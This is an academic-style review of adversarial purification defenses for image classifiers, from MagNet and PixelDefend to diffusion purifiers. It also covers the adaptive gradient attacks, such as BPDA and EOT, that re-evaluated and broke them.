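# Adversarial purification defenses and the adaptive attacks that broke them

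## 2017 to 2018: the first purifiers and how they were broken

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Typically, the attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, so that an image classifier mistakes, say, a dog for a truck. Adversarial purification defenses try to remove such changes by transforming every input before it reaches the classifier, usually with a generative model (one that has learned what realistic data look like).

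The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, measured per pixel (ℓ∞) or as the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2). Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack within the budget. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in repeated small steps that raise the classifier's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used this attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

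An attacker's knowledge matters as much as its budget. A white-box attacker knows the classifier and the defense, while a grey-box attacker knows only the classifier. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is final, with full knowledge of it.

Purification is based on the guess that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the tiny region of the space of all possible images that natural images occupy. Classifiers learn only from points in that region, so if the guess is right, projecting adversarial examples back onto the manifold should make the classifier label them correctly.

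### The first purifiers

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a defense on this picture. They trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, only on clean images, so that they would copy natural images well and anything else badly. MagNet's detector treats the copying error as a distance from the manifold and rejects inputs whose error exceeds a threshold. Its reformer replaces each remaining input with the autoencoder's copy, which the classifier then labels. Against attackers who didn't know the defense's parameters, MagNet kept more than 99% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) for nine of ten attacks.

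Meng and Chen also attacked the reformer and the classifier together, and every adversarial example succeeded. They decided that white-box security was unachievable and relied on secrecy instead. The defender trains many different autoencoders and picks one at random at run time, so an attacker who knows the method but not the parameters has to fool all of them. This raised accuracy from 0 to 80%.

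A denoiser can also fail after removing most of the noise, because the classifier can amplify what remains. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At a budget of 16, the paper's first denoiser cut the average distance from the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet the classifier got only 13.8% of the images right, compared with 14.4% with no defense. The leftover noise grew from layer to layer inside the classifier. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is therefore trained to minimize the gap between the classifier's late-layer outputs for the denoised and clean images, instead of the gap between their pixels. HGD won the defense competition at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. However, according to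 a footnote in the paper, its "white-box" tests used attackers who did not know the denoiser was there.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, used no generative model. JPEG compression discards small pixel variations, including some adversarial ones. Total variation minimization drops a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image consistent with the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs, drawn from a library of a million, so that no pixel in the result comes from the attacker. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defense stopped 60% of grey-box and 90% of black-box attacks on ImageNet (a black-box attacker also lacks the classifier's parameters). They attributed this success to the last two methods being random and non-differentiable.

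### PixelDefend

PixelDefend replaces the loose notion of distance from the manifold with an explicit probability. It uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts an image one value at a time, row by row, and so assigns every image X a likelihood:

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Song and colleagues first checked whether adversarial examples really have low probability. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and ranked each new image's likelihood among those of the training images. Clean test images were spread almost evenly across the ranks, while adversarial images were concentrated at the bottom. But random noise of the same size also lowered images' ranks, and the classifier still labeled 87% of the noisy images correctly. Adversarial images therefore do have low probability, but that isn't what fools the classifier.

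The purifier looks for the most probable image X* within a distance ε_defend of the input. Solving this exactly is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimizer mostly ended up at *less* probable images. PixelDefend goes greedily instead:

1. Start at the top left corner and visit every color value of every pixel in order.
2. Ask the PixelCNN for the probabilities of all 256 possible values, given the pixels already purified.
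3. Keep the most probable value that lies within ε_defend of the original, and move on.

ε_defend is hard to choose because it must be large enough to remove the adversarial change but small enough that images don't all drift towards the same most typical picture. With ε_defend at 16 and an attack budget of 8, PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack tried, compared with 0% for the undefended network. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. The 70% reported in the paper's abstract comes from combining PixelDefend with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples.

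Song and colleagues tried to attack the purifier and classifier together by writing the purification out as one very deep network and differentiating through it. The gradients vanished, the attack returned images identical to the originals, and generating 100 of them took ten hours. They also argued that two separately trained models are hard to fool at once. Most of this evidence shows only that adversarial examples are hard to find, and they could still exist. Song and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the defense.

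### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator G turns a short random vector z into an image, and a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, Defense-GAN treats the range of G, the set of all images G can produce, as the data manifold.

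To classify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimizes

||G(z) − x||²

and gives the classifier G(z) in place of x. The search is itself gradient descent: L steps from a random starting point, repeated from R different starts, keeping the best result. If the GAN has learned the data well, a clean image has a near-perfect twin in the range and loses little. The generator never learned to draw adversarial noise, so the noise should disappear.

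Defense-GAN's accuracy depends heavily on both the number of starts and the number of search steps, L. On MNIST, with L at 100, going from one start to twenty raised accuracy under a simple black-box attack from 53% to 95%, because a single search often gets stuck in a poor local minimum. Adding steps kept raising clean accuracy up to L = 1,600, but accuracy under attack peaked at about 93% and then fell to 91%, because a long enough search begins to rebuild the adversarial noise along with the digit.

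Using L = 200 search steps and R = 10 random starting points, Samangouei and colleagues reported 92% to 99% accuracy on MNIST under three white-box attacks. Without the defense, accuracy under the same attacks was 2% to 33%. They argued that an attacker has to backpropagate through all L steps of the search, which becomes impractical as L grows. Giving the attacker the random starting points hardly changed the results.

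### Obfuscated gradients

In all these defenses, the attacker's gradient breaks down or the tests never computed it through the defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that a broken gradient gives no lasting protection. They studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, another large machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or unusable gradients that make an attack fail even though adversarial examples exist. They broke six of the seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

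*Shattered gradients* come from operations with no useful derivative, such as the rounding inside JPEG compression. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier g forward, but when computing gradients swaps in a simple differentiable stand-in. For a purifier the obvious stand-in is the identity function, which gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

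where f is the classifier and x̂ the current image. In words: purify the image, take the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and apply that step to the unpurified one. This works because g(x) ≈ x, and a purifier has to satisfy that anyway or it would ruin clean images.

A toy example shows how BPDA works. Suppose the input is a single number x, the purifier rounds it to one decimal, and the classifier outputs A when the result exceeds 0.55 and B otherwise. At x = 0.62, the purifier returns 0.6 and the label is A. Changing x slightly still gives 0.6, so the true gradient is zero and PGD has no direction in which to move x. With BPDA, the attacker ignores the rounding, but only in the backward pass. The classifier's score for A rises with its input, so the attacker lowers x, say by 0.04 a step. The first step reaches 0.58, which still rounds to 0.6, so the label is still A. The approximate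 gradient is still nonzero, so the attacker can take a second step to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the label to B.

BPDA uses its differentiable stand-in for the purifier only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions against PixelDefend, the attack was completely ineffective. The approximation makes each step slightly inaccurate, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Against the diffusion purifiers of 2022 and later, the approximation was too crude.

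*Stochastic gradients* come from randomized defenses. A gradient computed for one random crop says little about the next one. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages over many draws t from the defense's distribution of transformations T:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))], with t drawn from T

The attacker samples several transformations at each step, averages their gradients and follows the average.

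*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from defenses that loop, like PixelDefend's pass over the pixels or Defense-GAN's search. The attacker gets around them by reparameterization, writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the purifier g leaves its outputs unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then optimize z through the classifier, f(h(z)), without differentiating through the loop.

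Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defender could have checked for. One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones, and black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones. An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, because it can turn the image into anything. In Defense-GAN's own white-box evaluation, an attack with unlimited ℓ2 distortion fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%, which suggests that the attack was broken.

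### The breaks

MagNet and HGD were broken without any of these techniques. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked MagNet in the setting its designers had chosen, where the defender's autoencoders are secret. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, searched for images that fooled all of them, and tested those images on the real defense. It assigned the attacker's chosen wrong label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 distortion was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an undefended classifier. MagNet therefore increased the distortion an attacker needed by roughly 40 to 50%, but did not make the classifier secure. Choosing randomly among autoencoders helps only if they fail on different inputs, and these mostly failed on the same ones.

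In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar purifier that cleans an image in one pass through a generator, with 100% success on both datasets. Their attack made the purifier enlarge the perturbations it was meant to remove. The average distance between the adversarial images and the originals rose from 4.3 before purification to 5.8 after it.

HGD is an ordinary differentiable network, so an attacker can run PGD through the denoiser and the classifier as one model. Athalye and Carlini (2018) did this with unmodified PGD in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, they reduced accuracy to 0% and caused every image to be classified as the wrong label they had chosen for it. HGD's competition win had shown robustness only to a much weaker attacker, one unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner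 had defined this attacker as extremely weak, useful for showing that some defenses failed even against it, but later papers used it as a standard to pass.

Breaking Guo and colleagues' transformations took more techniques. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping, BPDA against JPEG compression, and both against total variation minimization and quilting. The strongest of these defenses had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1% of the image's, but its accuracy fell to 0% under these attacks. Quilting failed even though it discards every pixel the attacker touched, because the attacker can still influence which clean patches the defense selects.

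Athalye and colleagues cut PixelDefend's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (the same 8 steps on the pixel scale). They used BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, so they did not have to differentiate through the deep unrolled network that had made Song and colleagues' own attack fail. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy at that budget. On the ten hours of computing, Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down does not make a model more robust.

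Athalye and colleagues first attacked Defense-GAN by reparameterization. They set x′ = G(z), where G is the generator, and searched over z for an image close to the original that the classifier gets wrong. They found one every time on MNIST, with an average ℓ2 perturbation of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, which contradicts the assumption behind the method (the theory of such on-manifold errors came later).

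Yet these images failed against the actual defense. A perfect projector would have returned them unchanged, because they were already in the generator's range. Defense-GAN's search starts from random vectors and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it returns a nearby image instead. An attack that minimizes distortion tends to stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, and this small shift can move the image back across. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 55% with a budget of 0.0051 per pixel, or a total ℓ2 length of about 4. Defense-GAN's remaining robustness came from errors in its projection, which an attacker can plan for.

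Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, did so in a 2019 revision of their paper. They too searched the generator's latent space, but asked for a z whose image stays misclassified when it moves a little:

maximize over z: E[loss(C(G(z) + σ·τ/||τ||), y)], subject to ||G(z) − x|| / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here C is the classifier, y the true label, τ random noise, σ its size, and 784 the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The noise simulates Defense-GAN's imprecise projection, and averaging over it is another use of EOT. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues had used (20,000 search steps and 20 starts). With the original 200 steps and 10 starts, the projection varies more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tuned the noise size for each image, trying six values, and reduced accuracy to 5%.

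These tests allow perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 4, nearly three times the average needed to fool an undefended MNIST classifier, and neither paper reports Defense-GAN's accuracy at a tighter limit. The results can still be fairly compared with the claimed 92% to 99% accuracy, because the strongest attack Samangouei and colleagues used had no ℓ2 limit.

Jalal and colleagues then used the generator to train the classifier. They searched the generator's range for pairs of similar images that the classifier labeled differently, and trained the classifier to treat them alike. They alternated this with ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, accuracy under PGD was 96%, compared with 92% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

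## 2018 to 2022: purifiers that repair an image step by step

Even a perfect purifier fails if the classifier mislabels images on the data manifold. Such images already look natural, so the purifier returns them unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had found some in the range of Defense-GAN's generator. In 2018, two other groups studied how these on-manifold adversarial examples arise.

### Errors on the manifold

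In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as "Adversarial Spheres"), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. They trained a small network on 50 million points, and it then labeled 20 million new ones without error. Next they ran PGD, rescaling the point to its original radius after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

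They then proved that any classifier with a small but constant error rate has this problem on the spheres. If it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With n = 500 and 1% errors, d is about 2.33 / 22.4, or 0.10. The reason is that in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. The errors are farthest from everything else when they all sit in one cap around a pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the other points are.

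The theorem assumes that the data cover a sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. With unlimited training data, a simpler network that suited the task learned a perfect boundary, and the adversarial examples disappeared. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attack.

Real images also don't cover a sphere evenly. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the data but lies an average of 6.59 away from the digits. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so geometry alone doesn't force errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the sphere result alone probably doesn't explain practical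 adversarial examples.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the manifold picture on images. They generated a dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold and could project ordinary adversarial examples back onto it. The projection almost always returned the original image, which means the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold. This result favors purification, because a perfect projection would undo most ordinary attacks.

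They then attacked along the manifold. An encoder turned each image into a short code z, the attack changed the code by a small amount ζ, and a decoder turned the result back into an image:

maximize over ζ: loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ||ζ||∞ ≤ 0.3

Here f is the classifier and y the true label. The attack made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They became rarer as more training data lowered the classifier's test error, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new natural data.

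Their method requires a model of each class's manifold. For data other than the synthetic fonts, they had to approximate the manifold with generative models. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, most of the on-manifold examples did not look very realistic.

On-manifold errors therefore limit the accuracy of even a perfect purifier, but they don't explain why PixelDefend kept only 9% accuracy. Real purifiers also fail to remove some off-manifold changes. The next purifiers tried to clean the image more thoroughly by changing it in many small steps, each guided by a learned gradient.

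### Langevin dynamics on an energy-based model

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used an energy-based model. This is a network U that assigns each image a single number, its energy, and so defines a probability:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

Images with lower energy are more probable. Nobody can compute Z, the sum of exp(−U) over all possible images, but purification doesn't require it. Z is the same for every image, so it drops out of the gradient of log p(x), which is −∇U(x). This gradient, called the score, points towards more probable images.

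To purify an image x, Hill and colleagues apply the Langevin update 1,500 times:

x ← x − (η²/2)∇U(x) + ηz

The middle term moves the image slightly towards lower energy. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise z, which keeps the image from settling in the nearest energy minimum. The step size η sets the balance between the two. With the noise scaled by η and the gradient by η²/2, the images are distributed approximately according to p if the process runs long enough.

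Hill and colleagues set η to 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Over 1,500 steps the noise alone would shift a typical pixel by about 0.39 (0.01 × √1500), twelve times an attack budget of 8/255, but the gradient keeps pulling the image back towards natural ones. A very long run would erase both the adversarial change and the object in the picture. The defense relies on an intermediate stage, in which the image drifts among similar images of the same class but has not yet crossed into another. Runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, and the gains leveled off at around 2,000 steps.

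With most energy-based models, long runs make the images drift into oversaturated colors that a classifier can't classify correctly. Hill and colleagues fixed this by switching to a different algorithm partway through training, after which images stayed realistic even over long runs.

The noise also makes the prediction random, so one run can mislabel an image that most runs get right. They therefore defined the defended classifier as the average of its outputs over all possible runs, and estimated that average from 150 runs. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 84%, compared with 95% for the classifier alone. Under BPDA with EOT, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the defense's accuracy was 54.9%. In their comparison, standard adversarial training reached 45.8% and the best version of it 62.5%. The classifier behind the purifier was trained only on ordinary images, and plain PGD reduced its accuracy to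 0% when it was used on its own.

Hill and colleagues called BPDA with EOT the strongest known attack on such defenses and did not differentiate through the 1,500 steps. They argued that an attacker can't get informative gradients through the Langevin process because it is chaotic and magnifies tiny differences between inputs. Song and colleagues had defended PixelDefend with a similar argument, and the same objection applies here.

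### SOAP: lowering a self-supervised loss

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, proposed a purifier, SOAP, that needs no separate generative model. They train the classifier together with an auxiliary task that requires no labels. An adversarial change that distorts the classifier's internal representation should also spoil its performance on the auxiliary task, and the defender can measure that without knowing the true label. They tried three tasks:

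- **Reconstruction:** rebuild the image from the internal representation.
- **Rotation prediction:** recognize whether someone has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- **Label consistency:** give the same prediction for two differently altered copies of the image.

The purifier is PGD in reverse. Each step changes the input in the direction that lowers the auxiliary loss L_aux, and then clips the total change δ to a purification budget ε_pfy:

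δ ← clip(δ − γ · sign(∇L_aux(x + δ)), −ε_pfy, ε_pfy)

where γ is the step size. The defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so SOAP tries several values of ε_pfy and keeps the smallest one that minimizes the auxiliary loss.

A low auxiliary loss is only indirect evidence of a correct label. An attacker who knows the auxiliary task can search for a change that raises the classification loss while keeping the auxiliary loss low, which leaves the purifier little to correct. Shi and colleagues tried an attack that targeted both losses and reported that SOAP withstood it.

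### ADP: adding noise and following a learned score

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial purification with score-based generative models*, trained a network to output the score directly. They argued that a purifier uses only the gradient of the energy, and that a model can predict energies well while getting their gradients wrong.

The training method, denoising score matching, works as follows. Take a clean image x and add Gaussian noise of size σ to get a noisy image y. Then train a network s to output the direction from y back to x, by minimizing

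E ||s(y) − (x − y)/σ²||²

Many clean images could have produced the same y, so the best possible network points towards their average:

s(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

The right-hand side equals the score of the noisy images, by Tweedie's formula. A network trained only to remove noise therefore also learns the direction toward more probable images. Yoon and colleagues trained with many noise levels so that the network could handle perturbations of different sizes.

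Their purifier, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), first adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, eight times the usual attack budget. The noise swamps the adversarial change and turns the image into the kind of input the network has trained on. ADP then takes ten steps along the score,

x ← x + α·s(x)

with a step size α that adapts to the image. Unlike Langevin dynamics, it adds no noise between steps. The classifier averages its predictions over ten runs.

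*PurSAMERE* (2026), a paper on a later purifier, points out that a process that follows the score can stop wherever the score is zero, even if that is a saddle point of the probability or a place where the network has wrongly learned a zero.

### The re-evaluations

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on every input, including SOAP and ADP. Seven of them purify the input, and the other two, SODEF and closed-loop control, adjust the classifier's internal activations. Croce and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defense. They mostly used APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and added BPDA or EOT where a defense required them.

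| Defense | What it does to each input | Inference time | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured | Base classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes its features through a differential equation with stable end points | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the activations layer by layer | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | Raises the classifier's loss for all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
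| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the classifier's first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| SOAP | Lowers a self-supervised loss | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Makes the image look clean to a detector, in one step | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-Purifier | Makes the image look clean to a detector, in several steps | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification | Lowers a loss that compares altered copies with other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
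| ADP | Adds noise and follows the score | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the budget was 2/255. Inference times are multiples of the base classifier's.

Five of the nine defenses were built on classifiers that were already robust. Four of them reduced that robustness, and the fifth, the anti-adversary defense, had no effect. It pushes an image towards the classifier's existing prediction, which can't change that prediction. This does flatten the loss, which weakens attacks that rely on it, so Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label. The other four defenses improved on their base classifiers, but those had little or no robustness. ADP's gain was by far the largest, from 0% to 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy without multiplying the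 computation for each prediction by 176.

Some of the inflated claims came from misusing AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When AutoAttack fails to fool a classifier, it returns the original image by default. Researchers who ran it on the base classifier and then fed the results to their defense were therefore testing mostly clean images. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% in this kind of test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred the highest-loss images instead.

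SOAP's claimed robust accuracy of 51.0% was measured with a one-step attack on the classifier without the purifier. In SOAP's original evaluation, one-step attacks often beat PGD, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed. Croce and colleagues used BPDA, but averaged the gradient over all the intermediate images of the purification instead of taking it only at the last one. This pushes all of these images towards a wrong label, and after 1,000 attack steps it reduced SOAP's robust accuracy to 3.7%.

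Yoon and colleagues had evaluated ADP using PGD with BPDA and EOT. BPDA was unnecessary, because ADP only adds noise and passes the image through differentiable networks. Croce and colleagues differentiated through the ten steps directly, averaged over 200 runs, and measured 33.7% accuracy. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) similarly found that ADP kept 66.9% accuracy under BPDA but 33.5% under PGD with EOT and direct gradients. Accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard benchmark, was 59.5%, so it would also have greatly overstated ADP's robustness.

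BPDA probably did so much worse because a purifier and its stand-in can return similar images yet have very different gradients. A purifier removes changes in some directions but not in others. BPDA treats all directions alike, so the attacker uses much of the allowed perturbation on changes that the purifier then removes, whereas the exact gradient shows which changes survive.

Croce and colleagues listed Hill and colleagues' energy-based purifier but did not test it, and its 54.9% accuracy under attack stood until May 2026. Hill and two co-authors then broke a version of it in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) by differentiating through all 1,500 Langevin steps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 6.1% on 510 CIFAR-10 images, at the same budget of 8/255.

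However, they attacked a retrained model. Each Langevin step already contains the gradient of U, so differentiating through the step requires U's second derivative:

derivative of one step = I − (η²/2)∇²U(x)

where I is the identity matrix. The original network used leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. That leaves only I, which is exactly what BPDA assumes, and a full-gradient attack on the original model would be no stronger than BPDA. Du and colleagues therefore trained the same architecture with a smooth activation function.

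Under BPDA with EOT, the smooth model kept 49.8% accuracy and the original 53.5%. Retraining therefore weakened the defense only slightly, and exact gradients account for nearly all of the fall to 6.1%. The original model probably has similar adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss because its second derivatives are zero, but Du and colleagues left attacks on non-smooth models to future work.

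## 2022 to 2026: diffusion purifiers and the dispute over their robustness

ADP added noise to an image once and then followed a learned score for ten steps. Diffusion models combine noise and scores more systematically. During training, they learn the score for images at every noise level, from almost no noise to pure noise. They can then turn pure noise into a new image by removing a little noise at a time.

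Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses only the last part of this process. It first adds noise to the input x in a single step:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t* rises from 0 to 1. DiffPure then runs the denoising process from t* back to 0 in small steps, each of which follows the score and adds a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

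Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise, by increasing t*, makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much their distributions differ, keeps falling. However, too much noise also erases the object in the picture. In their tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. They used t* = 0.1 for their main CIFAR-10 result.

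The theorem doesn't quantify how similar the two distributions are at that point. With the usual noise schedule, the noise on each pixel is about five times the attack budget of 8/255. But the noise is random, while an attacker can coordinate changes to all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image. Such a change can have a length of up to 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.16 in any one direction. The attack can therefore move the image by about ten standard deviations of the noise, and DiffPure depends on the denoiser to undo that.

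DiffPure had 89.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% under AutoAttack for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size that used no extra data. It also seemed to resist kinds of attack that adversarially trained classifiers had not seen in training. Against ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, DiffPure with a smaller classifier kept 70.9% accuracy, while a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 19.2%.

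Guided variants such as GDMP also pull the image towards the original input during denoising. This preserves more of the image's content, but the original input may already contain the adversarial perturbation.

### Getting the gradient right

To compute the gradient of DiffPure, an attacker has to differentiate through about a hundred passes of a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal activations for every pass, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards through the purification to compute the gradient. This method needs little memory, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver is accurate.

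Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total noise as the full defense in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through the surrogate, which fits in memory, and tests the resulting images on the full defense. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients. GDMP's accuracy fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% with the surrogate.

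Measured robustness also depended on the attack. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, 17 points more than under PGD with EOT. They also found that guidance made GDMP less robust. Its accuracy under attack was 38.4% without guidance and 6.9% with a stronger form of guidance based on structural similarity, although clean accuracy rose from 87.7% to 93.8%. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found that purification reduced one such classifier's accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

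Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, suspected that gradients vanish on the way back through thousands of layers. They therefore added a loss at intermediate steps:

maximize the average over t of w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)

Here xₜ is the image at noise level t while noise is being added, x′ₜ is the image at the same level during denoising, d is the distance between them, and w(t) is a weight. A large distance means the denoiser has reconstructed the image poorly at that level. The gradient of this loss passes through fewer layers than a gradient that starts at the classifier. But the classifier can still label a badly reconstructed image correctly, so increasing the extra loss doesn't always help the attacker.

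DiffAttack also saves memory with a form of gradient checkpointing, which works as follows:

1. Run the whole purification, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Go back to the last step, recompute it with all its activations, and find the gradient with respect to that step's input.
3. Discard the activations and repeat for the step before, multiplying the gradients by the chain rule.

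Checkpointing keeps only one step's activations in memory at a time. The attacker computes each step twice, which roughly doubles the computing time, but the gradient is exact. Du and colleagues, who also used checkpointing, needed 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 for the adjoint method and 4 for the surrogate.

Small programming errors can spoil the result. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found several in earlier attacks. For example, rounding could make the recomputed steps use slightly different times from the original steps, and some programs ignored gradients that pass through a defense's guidance.

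MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance gradients misses almost all of the input's effect on the output. Its reported accuracy under attack, measured without those gradients, was 92.7%. Kassis and colleagues restored them and measured 25.8%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

They also ran DiffAttack with their corrected gradients. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, it did no better under majority voting than a standard attack without DiffAttack's extra losses. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier, it did worse, leaving 42.2% accuracy where the standard attack left 32.8%.

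### What counts as a successful attack

DiffPure can label the same image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Most early evaluations purified each finished adversarial example once and recorded the label. *DiffHammer*, a 2024 attack paper, proposed a worst-of-N test, in which the attack succeeds if any of N purifications leads to a wrong label. The test represents an attacker who can submit the same image several times, for example to a login system that blocks users after ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues added a majority vote, in which the defense purifies the image N times and returns the most common label.

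Suppose a perturbed image is misclassified after 20% of purification runs. It is classified correctly in a single run with probability 0.80. A worst-of-ten test counts even one failure as a success for the attacker, so the image passes with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. It passes a majority vote of ten with probability 0.99, because the vote goes wrong only if at least six runs fail.

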